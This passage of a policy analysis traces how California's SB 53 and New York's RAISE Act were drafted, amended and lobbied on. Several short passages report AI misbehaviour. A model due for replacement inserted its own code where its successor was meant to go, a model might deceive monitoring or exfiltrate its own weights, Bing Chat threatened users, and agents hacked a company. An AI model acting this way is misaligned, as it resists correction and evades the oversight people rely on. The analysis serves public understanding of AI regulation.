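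Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, a demand similar to Lofgren's. He wanted it to keep pace with the technology as well. The bill already required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, though the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum.

Newsom's veto message did not rest on open-source development or harm to startups, the two themes of the public campaign against the bill. In mid-September, however, he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community. That remark is better evidence that opponents had influenced him than anything in the message, but it doesn't show which opponents did or whether he would have signed a bill that satisfied them. On the day of the veto, he turned to a group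 of academic advisers that included Li, and the group's report shaped the next bill. Mandatory audits and shutdown duties disappeared from California's proposals until 2026.

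## California's expert report and the expansion of SB 53

Many of the amendments to SB 1047 reduced developers' duties, but its successor, SB 53, gained duties in the summer of 2025. Wiener expanded it from a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing into one that required developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. He credited the academic advisers Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The advisers had published a draft of their advice and asked for comments, so there is a public record of part of how requests made their way into the bill.

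### The working group and its draft

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Five senior advisers and 13 writers and editors joined them, all from Stanford, Carnegie or Berkeley. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft, including Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

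The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. In *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, Ramirez lists four requests to lawmakers: require companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities, have independent third parties evaluate the models, protect whistleblowers, and assess whether the government needs a system for learning about harmful models. CalMatters described the disclosure request more mildly, as encouraging companies to warn other developers who make their own versions of a model. Either way, the draft contained the main ideas of the July bill before any public comments arrived.

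Anyone could comment on the draft report through an online form until 8 April, three weeks after publication. The form had five optional, open-ended questions, including what would affect California's path on AI and where scientists were struggling to agree. *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (Gill, 2025) passed the request on to computing researchers. More than 60 submissions came in, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

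The group promised not to publish the responses or attribute them to anyone, which may have drawn franker comments from companies. Only a few respondents published their own, so outsiders cannot see what most of the companies wanted.

### What changed after the comments

The final report appeared on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, attribute their revisions jointly to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change". They credit feedback in general, but never a particular comment for a particular change, and they write that they still disagree with many of the criticisms. They record these changes, among others:

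- On transparency, they acknowledged that mandatory disclosure can raise First Amendment problems, and stressed that it works best when it has a purpose and leads to action. They added material on whistleblowers who are not employees and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.
- On adverse event reporting, their term for incident reporting, they put more weight on starting with a narrow definition, because a flood of reports could hide the important ones. They also mentioned reporting fatigue, and the immunity that an aviation safety system offers to people who report.
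- On third-party evaluation, they clarified that the "safe harbors" they wanted would protect outside researchers who test models, not AI companies. They also suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutes.
- On scope, they criticized more strongly any threshold based only on the computing used in training, called for updating as the technology changes, and discussed models that other people have modified.

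The best evidence that a comment influenced the report is its treatment of free speech. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group that published its comments, the draft listed several interests that might conflict with mandatory disclosure, including privacy, security and trade secrets. The center asked the working group to address the First Amendment too, since courts treat a requirement to convey a particular message as compelled speech. The final report adds freedom of expression to that list. It also cites the center's guide for the advice that courts are more likely to uphold a mandate if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Others may have raised the same point, but the citation suggests that the working group had read the center's work.

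The center also wanted every disclosure to serve a clear purpose, so that developers could not satisfy the law with token documents. Bommasani and colleagues report that several respondents called for "purposeful" transparency, and they use the same word in their account of the revision. This is the closest they come to linking a comment to a change.

Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, raised a different concern. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* calls safe harbors that limit developers' liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is unknown. The clarification about researchers addresses this concern, though the expert group may never have intended to shield companies.

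Other requests seem to have failed. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the state to encourage developers to let qualified outsiders test models before release. It also suggested transparency reports at regular intervals, because many small updates can add up to a very different model. The working group recorded no change on either. Respondents disagreed about computing thresholds. Arnold and colleagues called them "an excellent initial filter", while others wanted the working group to dismiss them more firmly. The working group strengthened its criticism but concluded that, if the state used such thresholds at all, they might work best as a first filter.

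Events probably explain some of the revisions better than comments do. The group added several paragraphs on new evidence of risk, including evidence that emerged after the draft. In May, for example, Anthropic put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### The July expansion

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The version that the state Senate passed by 37 to 0 revived the whistleblower protections and CalCompute from SB 1047. The expanded text is dated 8 July, three weeks after the final report, and Wiener announced it the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He wrote that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations and turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The US Senate had just voted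 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

Wiener had already sought safety protocols and incident reports in 2024, so he did not need the report for the idea. It probably helped him more as political cover, because Newsom could not easily argue that recommendations from his own advisers lacked evidence.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added further duties at a hearing on 16 July, and its staff credited the report for several of them. The table lists four of the group's recommendations beside the corresponding clauses.

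| Recommendation | SB 53 as amended on 8 July | Added by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices and pre-release tests | Publish a safety and security protocol, and a transparency report for each new model | Both must include the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous |
| Independent outsiders evaluate models | Disclose how the developer uses outside assessors and what access they had | From 2030, an annual audit of whether the developer follows its own protocol |
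| Developers must report incidents and users may; start with a narrow definition | Report four kinds of incident to the attorney general within 15 days; the public may report too | Report within 24 hours if a threat is imminent; attorney general publishes an anonymized annual summary |
| Thresholds suit their purpose and can change | More than 10^26 operations; attorney general may redefine who is covered from 2027 | Annual revenue of $100 million as well |

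Some of the bill's wording is too close to the report's to be a coincidence. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. The bill's July text required developers to publish the time and extent of the access, whether the assessors were independent, and any constraints on their work or their freedom to discuss it. Bommasani and colleagues also listed three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early developers can tell that it applies to them, how easily they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The bill directed the attorney general to weigh nearly the same three, in the same order, when deciding which developers to cover.

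The group's final report puts more emphasis than its draft did on models that a company uses internally. The July text of SB 53 added a corresponding duty for developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Comments on the draft may have prompted the group's change and thereby led to the new duty, but the group recorded the change without giving its reason.

The Center for Democracy & Technology had also asked that developers disclose how they judge their safeguards and how they decide a model is safe enough to release. The July text required developers to disclose how they judge their safeguards and, if a release would pose a catastrophic risk, their reasons for going ahead. Wiener's staff could have taken these clauses from the center's letter, from similar points in the report, or from companies' existing policies.

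SB 53's incident reporting rules closely followed the expert report, requiring developers to report incidents and letting the public do so voluntarily. However, the bill's definition of an incident was broader than the group's advice might suggest. It included theft of model weights and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, even if nobody was harmed.

The audit requirement matched the report less closely. In their section on outside evaluation, Bommasani and colleagues proposed legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits. The July text contained no such protection. The committee instead brought back mandatory audits and presented them as the group's recommendation. But the group valued outside evaluators partly because they had no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, and it classed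 contractors as "second parties", so an auditor paid by the developer would be a second party. The 2030 start date was meant to give an auditing industry time to grow, which at least addressed respondents' complaint that the field was immature. The legislature dropped the audits in September.

The revenue threshold went against the group's advice. The group had cautioned against customary measures of company size because a small company can build an influential and risky model, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The committee wanted to spare startups the burden, which the group had accepted as a legitimate reason to exempt small businesses, but the group thought the exemption could leave out important developers.

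### Liability, delay and the demand for evidence

David Evan Harris of Berkeley, who had reviewed the draft, criticized the final report within a week. In *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) objected that it gave no substantive consideration to whether injured people should be able to hold AI companies liable. They argued that Newsom had stalled liability legislation for at least two years, intentionally or not, by vetoing SB 1047 and commissioning a report that arrived more than halfway through the next session. They compared this with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and feared that legislators would now expect Newsom to veto any liability bill. They thought scams, deepfakes and discriminatory software were already enough evidence to act.

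The charge of delay looked weaker two weeks later, when Senator Scott Wiener used the report to expand SB 53 in the same session. Stein and Harris were right about liability. Wiener later assured readers that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

Arnold and colleagues, a team of lawyers, had argued in their comments to the group that liability suits uncertain conditions and is compatible with innovation if lawmakers scope it correctly. Bommasani and colleagues do not mention liability in their summary of the feedback. In their discussion of outside evaluation, they present it as a legal risk that companies might reduce by disclosing more. They concede that transparency is often insufficient for accountability, which makes leaving liability out of the summary harder to justify.

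Before the draft appeared, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had argued more broadly that demanding a lot of evidence before acting favors industry, though it did not object to using evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and past success can mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research in order to postpone regulation.

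They also criticized individual members of the working group. They faulted a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, by Bommasani and 16 others, because five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Two of the five were Li and Percy Liang, who became a senior adviser to the working group. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The title page of the California report gives only Li's and Liang's Stanford affiliations. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about such ties, although an undisclosed interest does not make an argument wrong and the California report helped to impose new duties on developers.

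The group proposed that one purpose of the law should be to produce the evidence that was missing. Bommasani and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues in support of "evidence-generating policy", which includes public disclosure, access for researchers and incident reports. They also count simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They use tobacco and oil companies as warnings, but say that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

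Their position is close to that of Casper and colleagues, who argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Stein and Harris wanted the state to do more in the meantime. The July text shows why, since it allowed a developer to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if the developer published its reasons.

Disclosure also produces good evidence only if the developer's tests are sound. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that Epoch AI, a research organization, got substantially different results from OpenAI when it tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on a mathematics benchmark. The center wanted developers to publish enough detail for experts to repeat their tests. The July text only required developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders could repeat them.

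## The late amendments to California SB 53

Wiener amended SB 53 again on 2 September, less than seven weeks after the July version, and once more on 5 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly passed the 5 September text by 59 to 7 and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. No senator had voted against the shorter version in the spring. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

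The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which expanded the bill in July, documented both the July and September texts. Its first analysis, *SB 53* (2025), contains the July text with the committee's additions of 16 July. The committee reviewed the September text for a hearing on 11 September, the day before the Assembly voted. Its staff listed thirteen narrowings but left out two important cuts, and a few of the September changes made the bill stricter.

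### Audits and penalties

The July text required audits starting in 2030. Auditors had to check whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and report any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge. Without the check for clarity, a company could have passed by making vague promises. Auditors could see any material they reasonably needed and had to send the attorney general a short summary.

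Staff had argued hard for the audit clause in July. They compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and they wanted the state to create demand for AI auditors because the market had not. The September amendments removed the clause. Under the signed law, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but no outsider has to check whether it follows its own framework. The state has to learn of violations from company documents, incident reports or employees, so the limits on those channels matter more than they would have with an auditor.

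Staff said the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but this is accurate for only one kind of violation.

| Violation by a large developer | July maximum | Signed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous, such as a late document | $10,000, or nothing if the developer fixes a first violation within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
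| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the signed law, the fine depends on how serious the violation is, so a court would probably fine a company very little for posting a document late. But the late amendments removed the July bill's low caps on fines and the chance to fix a first minor violation without paying. In September, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill now allowed a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error", and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

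The amendments mainly reduced the fines for developers that knowingly create a danger more than once. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can face these fines, the maximum for each such violation fell from about 2 percent of that revenue to 0.2 percent.

The September text, which became law, also added an explicit duty for developers to comply with their framework. The July bill required them to write and implement a protocol and barred them from lying about following it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, had described the July bill as already requiring compliance, saying companies would publish their protocols "and then they will have to follow them" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

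### Which companies and models remained

The committee's staff noted that the July revenue threshold of $100 million matched a figure in Anthropic's recent proposal for transparency rules. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million but also created lighter duties for frontier developers below it.

The effect depends on a developer's revenue. A developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold and earns $300 million a year would have had every duty in the bill under the July text. Under the signed law, it must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower protections, but it does not need a safety framework. A developer with a similar model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July text, and now has the same limited duties as the larger developer. But the civil penalty applies only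 to large frontier developers, so the state cannot use it against a small company that ignores its reporting duties.

The signed law also covers fewer models. Under the July version, a large developer's protocol had to cover all its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) or explain why some posed no material catastrophic risk. The signed law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out smaller, specialized models even when a very large company makes them. Newsom signed it although he had objected to leaving out such models in his 2024 veto message.

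The amendments also made it harder to change the definitions of who is covered. An earlier version let the attorney general revise them. Under the signed law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them.

Developers also have less to disclose. The signed law has no separate requirement to explain a release decision, the terms of outside testing, the reproducibility of assessments or the ability to shut a model down. Large developers no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Instead, they send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office at least receives them regularly, whereas the July text let each developer choose its own timetable.

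### What counts as a critical safety incident

The reporting deadlines stayed at 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. The September text redirected the reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services and let developers amend a report when they learned more. It also changed the list of events that trigger the deadlines.

| Event | July text | Signed text | Does it require death or injury? |
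|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them | Any unauthorized access, modification or "exfiltration" (copying out) | The same, if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Same words, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk | No, because property damage above $1 billion can qualify |
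| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes "death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| Deception by a model | The model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | The same, if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |
| Crossing a danger threshold | A model reaches a threshold in the developer's own protocol for the first time | Absent | Not applicable |

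The late amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic harm. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of smaller thefts might together have reached $1 billion. The signed law requires a single incident. The July text also covered a model that helped someone else carry out a cyberattack, whereas the signed law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a chatbot to write the code for an attack on a power grid, directed the attack itself and caused $2 billion of damage, the July definition would have covered it. The signed one probably does not, unless the model also evaded someone's control.

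The late amendments removed property damage from the bill's definition of a reportable loss of control. Under the July version, a developer would have had to report a model that escaped its supervision and wrecked another company's database, but the signed law requires a report only if someone is hurt. Within a year, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the law's failure to cover the incident a mistake.

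Deception by a model is the only event that the signed law requires a developer to report before any damage occurs. The July text and the signed law both exclude behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The committee's staff describe an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was supposed to go. If the experiment was set up to provoke this, it would be exempt under either text. If a model did the same during ordinary work by deceiving its developer's monitoring, the July text would have required a report. The signed law requires one only if the developer also concludes that the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company reluctant to report could decide that it doesn't.

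Staff did not mention the removal of the threshold entry in their September list, although they had explained in July why such thresholds mattered. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Under the July text, a company whose model crossed one of these thresholds would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days, even if the model had not been released. Now the state may learn of it from the next summary on internal use, or the public may learn of it when the model is released.

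#### A theft under each text

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that intruders have copied the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has been hurt, and the intruders' motive is unknown.

Under the July text, the theft is already a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it to the attorney general by 16 March. If the developer finds messages suggesting the thieves are about to use the model in a deadly attack, it must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor or the federal government.

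Under the signed law, the developer has nothing to report because the theft has not resulted in death or injury, no catastrophic risk has materialized, and the model has not deceived anyone. The messages do not trigger the 24-hour rule, which applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. For a theft, the 24-hour deadline therefore cannot begin until someone has been killed or injured.

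If the thieves use the model on 1 June to disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft has arguably resulted in a death, and the developer has 15 days from discovering that to report it. The developer might not discover it for months, if ever, because it cannot see what a stolen copy does on other people's machines.

Other parts of the law help a little. A large developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights, so the state could fine the developer if the thieves got in because it had ignored its own security practices. But the state would first have to learn of the theft. An employee responsible for managing such risks could tell the attorney general if the danger was specific and substantial. If the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving the developer's monitoring, the deception entry might apply immediately.

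There is also a reasonable case against the July wording, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opened the wrong folder, and the expert group had warned that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. That is a reason to leave out trivial access, but it doesn't explain why the drafters also left out the theft of an entire model.

### Whistleblowers

The July text protected a developer's employees in general. It extended the same protection to contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. It also prevented a developer from using a contract to silence an outside firm that assessed its models.

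The signed law protects only a "covered employee", one responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Staff listed the removal of contractors and noted that it leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection. They did not list the removal of employees who lack that responsibility. The July text would have protected a product engineer who came across something alarming, but the signed law does not.

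The amendments also raised the threshold for a protected report. The July version required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The signed law requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk. Both versions also protect an employee who reports that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules.

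These cuts affect some people more than others, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. An engineer on a product team is therefore still protected if she reports that the company has broken its own framework, since SB 53 makes that illegal. She loses protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 doesn't protect an outside red-teamer in either case, and the general law is written for employees.

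CalChamber and its allies thought the whole chapter was unnecessary. They argued that existing laws on unsafe workplaces, corporate fraud and reports of illegal conduct already covered AI companies, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. The expert group had answered part of this in June, when it pointed out that a company might break no existing law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy.

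Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, took the opposite view from CalChamber and blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" is fair for contractors but too strong for a developer's risk staff, who can now report serious dangers even when no law is broken.

### Who asked for the changes

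The staff said that the September amendments addressed opposition concerns. This is a participant's account, and it is credible because the same staff had defended several of the deleted clauses in July. However, it supports only the general claim that opponents weakened the bill.

A 12 July letter from CalChamber and other technology trade associations is more specific. It responds to the 8 July text, and the next table compares its main requests with the bill.

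| Request of 12 July | July text | Signed text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not let the attorney general decide alone who is covered | Attorney general can do so by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Adopted |
| Resolve the conflict between "single incident" and "scheme, or course of conduct" | Both appear | Only "single incident" | Adopted |
| Exclude publicly available data, federal operations and immaterial contributions by a model | No such exclusions | All three excluded | Adopted |
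| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | All covered | Covered only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Partly adopted |
| Unify three overlapping definitions of risk | Three terms | "Dangerous capability" merged into "catastrophic risk" | Partly adopted |
| Stop requiring "specific detail" about safety practices | Required | Developer describes its approach | Adopted |
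| Forbid false statements only if intentional or reckless | No intent standard | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly adopted |
| Allow time to investigate before reporting | 15 days | 15 days, with later corrections | Partly adopted |
| Protect fewer whistleblowers than everyone "involved with" managing risk | All employees, and contractors involved with risk | Only employees "responsible for" managing risk | Adopted |
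| Stop defining contractors as employees | Contractors count as employees | Contractors have no protection | Exceeded |
| Cover models by risk, whatever the developer's size | Computing power and $100 million in revenue | Computing power, with the heaviest duties above $500 million | Refused |
| Limit responsibility for models that others modify | No clear limit | No clear limit | Refused |

Some of this documented evidence of influence is strong. The associations named six things to leave out of the definition of catastrophic risk, and the signed law excludes three of them almost exactly. That match is more distinctive than if the associations had only complained that the definition was vague and legislators had then shortened it. Still, another opponent may have sent Wiener a similar list.

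In the table's contractor request, the associations objected to calling contractors employees because it might confuse their legal status elsewhere. They suggested covering both groups by defining a "covered person" instead. The drafters removed contractors without adopting the new term, so either somebody else wanted contractors excluded or Wiener's office found deletion simpler.

There is weaker evidence of industry influence on the changes that safety advocates probably regret most. The associations could not have asked on 12 July for the removal of the audits, the $10 million penalty or the threshold reports, because the committee added all three on 16 July. They did ask for better incident definitions without "vague triggers", but that is not the same as proposing that a theft should count only after an injury. They opposed using developer size as a test, so the higher revenue threshold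 was hardly a concession to them, and they were still complaining about it in September. For each of these changes, only the timing suggests that a particular company or association was responsible.

Changes in the text are even harder to trace to Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright. It objected to a threshold based on $100 million in computing costs, which the July bill didn't contain. It also called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the planning requirements impractical for startups. The definition did become narrower, but CalChamber's group had made the same complaint about it in far more detail.

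California law lets legislators withhold the evidence that might settle these questions. The state's Public Records Act does not apply to the legislature. The Legislative Open Records Act does, but it exempts preliminary drafts and correspondence to and from individual legislators and their staff. Letters in a committee's official bill file are public, so anyone can read what CalChamber told the committee. But any email a company sent to Wiener's office in August 2025 can stay secret unless the sender or the recipient releases it.

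### OpenAI's letter and the subpoena to Encode

OpenAI published a letter to Newsom, dated 12 August 2025, in which its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged California to avoid rules that duplicated federal and European ones. He proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already made both commitments, so the proposal would have let it satisfy California's requirements without doing anything new.

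The signed law contains a much narrower version of this idea, which the July text lacked. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as acceptable alternatives if they are at least as strict as SB 53 and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. European commitments and private agreements between a company and an agency do not qualify. Staff discussed the clause under incident reporting and thought it might prepare the way for a national standard. A large developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards, but adopting them does not exempt it from any of the law's requirements.

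The evidence that OpenAI influenced the clause is a documented request from the company that partly matches the text. The match does not point to OpenAI specifically, since Anthropic also preferred a federal law and many companies dislike reporting the same event twice. If the clause was a response to OpenAI, the company got an option that the state controls instead of the exemption it had proposed.

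During the same month, OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. Calvin wrote on social media that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena arose from OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while the legislature was still debating SB 53.

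Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that OpenAI therefore had reason to ask who was behind Encode, and that such subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

The two men agree that OpenAI sent the subpoena but disagree about why. Encode had entered the court case, which gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Musk and money. It was a weaker reason to ask for Encode's messages with legislators, which would have shown OpenAI how a sponsor was negotiating a bill that applied to the company. But nothing links the subpoena to any particular amendment, and Encode remained a sponsor throughout. Kwon's claim about SB 53 is consistent with the official register of positions, which lists OpenAI as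 neither a supporter nor an opponent. Meta isn't listed either, but a company can lobby without registering a position with the committee, so its absence is poor evidence that it was neutral.

### Support for the weaker bill

Anthropic endorsed the bill in its narrowed form. Its letter mentions the confidential summaries on internal use, which were first added to the bill in September. The company argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It also preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic already published most of what the law would require, so compliance would cost it relatively little and would cost its less open competitors more. That gave it a commercial reason to support the bill, although its argument about competition would be just as valid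 coming from anyone else.

In July, the Secure AI Project and other supporters singled out for praise the attorney general's power to update the definitions and the duty to explain why a model was safe enough to release. Both provisions were gone by September, but the Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action still sponsored the bill. The list of supporters also included labor unions, the University of California and the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, though some may not have had time to react to the final text.

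The late amendments kept the framework, the duty to follow it, the 24-hour deadline, and the committee's July decision to lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The trade associations acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed, as the main industry groups had after the concessions on SB 1047. This time, however, the governor signed the bill. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon copied much of it.

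Wiener defended the result in Washington the following February, in remarks reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge how well it worked. He took the objections of OpenAI and similar companies as a sign that the law was "actually doing something". Those objections are weak evidence, because companies also object to rules that are merely expensive. The 2024 veto is a better defense, because it gave Wiener good reason to think that a stronger bill might again fail to become law.

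Wiener also predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor. His remark suggests that Newsom was the obstacle in 2025, but Wiener did not say so, and Newsom signed bills on independent audits seven months later. By then Wiener was running for Congress, and the amendments had become a campaign issue. In October 2026 he and his opponent, Connie Chan, argued on stage about the *San Francisco Public Press*'s coverage of AI (Stoll, 2026, *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*). The newspaper complained in its headline that the facts "got lost in the exchange".

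## New York's RAISE Act: a rewrite negotiated with the governor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, and the New York bill was considerably stricter. In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, got some of the provisions she had cut restored. She signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature replace it, and Gounardes introduced the replacement, S8828, on 8 January 2026.

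### Provisions lost before the June vote

Legislators had already cut parts of the bill that spring. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate, S6953-A, required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting when the law took effect. The auditor could see unredacted documents and had to list any violations and assess whether the company had given its compliance staff real authority. The developer then had to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

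The same version protected workers who warned the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of disaster, even if the company had broken no law. This protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability onto customers, and required anyone planning to train a large enough model to write a safety protocol first.

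None of this is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both houses passed. Legislators had also made it harder to blame a developer for harm that somebody else inflicted with its model. Under the earlier version, it was enough that the developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct to be foreseeable, and the developer to have had a reasonable way to prevent it.

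Hochul therefore did not remove the audits or the whistleblower protections, although anyone comparing an early draft with the final law might think she did. Neither came back in 2026. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, contrary to Crowell & Moring's statement that all three states' laws do.

It is harder to say who persuaded legislators to make these cuts. In May the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, joined Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and several other groups in a letter opposing the bill (*Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, R Street Institute, 2025). They called its benefits speculative and its harms "all too real", and asked why it exempted Empire AI, a computing project involving the state's universities, if powerful models were inherently dangerous. They urged lawmakers to reconsider the whole bill, so the letter is weak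 evidence about any single cut. Their argument about Empire AI failed, since the final law exempts the project by name and the June text did not.

### The campaign aimed at Hochul

The San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in favor. This is a rough measure of support, because a joint letter from eight organizations counts only once. The supporters included startups and venture capital firms as well as safety groups, so the industry was not united against the bill. The newspaper also cited polls showing that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it.

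Industry groups mostly opposed the bill. Tech:NYC (2025) said in its end-of-session statement that the legislation "misses the mark", though it wanted some form of regulation. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo opposing the legislation. It supported regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but thought these bills went much further, according to City & State (2025). The AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers and academics, told legislative leaders on 10 June that the bill would undermine New York's role in AI innovation.

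After the vote, opponents asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), did so on 17 June, objecting that the bill would make developers responsible for how other people used their tools and would eliminate legal protections that developers use to manage that risk. The objection about legal protections fits the contract clause in the earlier version better than the bill that passed, which had no such clause. Another trade association, NetChoice, made its case in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*. It called the bill's liability vague, warned of a patchwork of state laws, and argued that the bill compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment.

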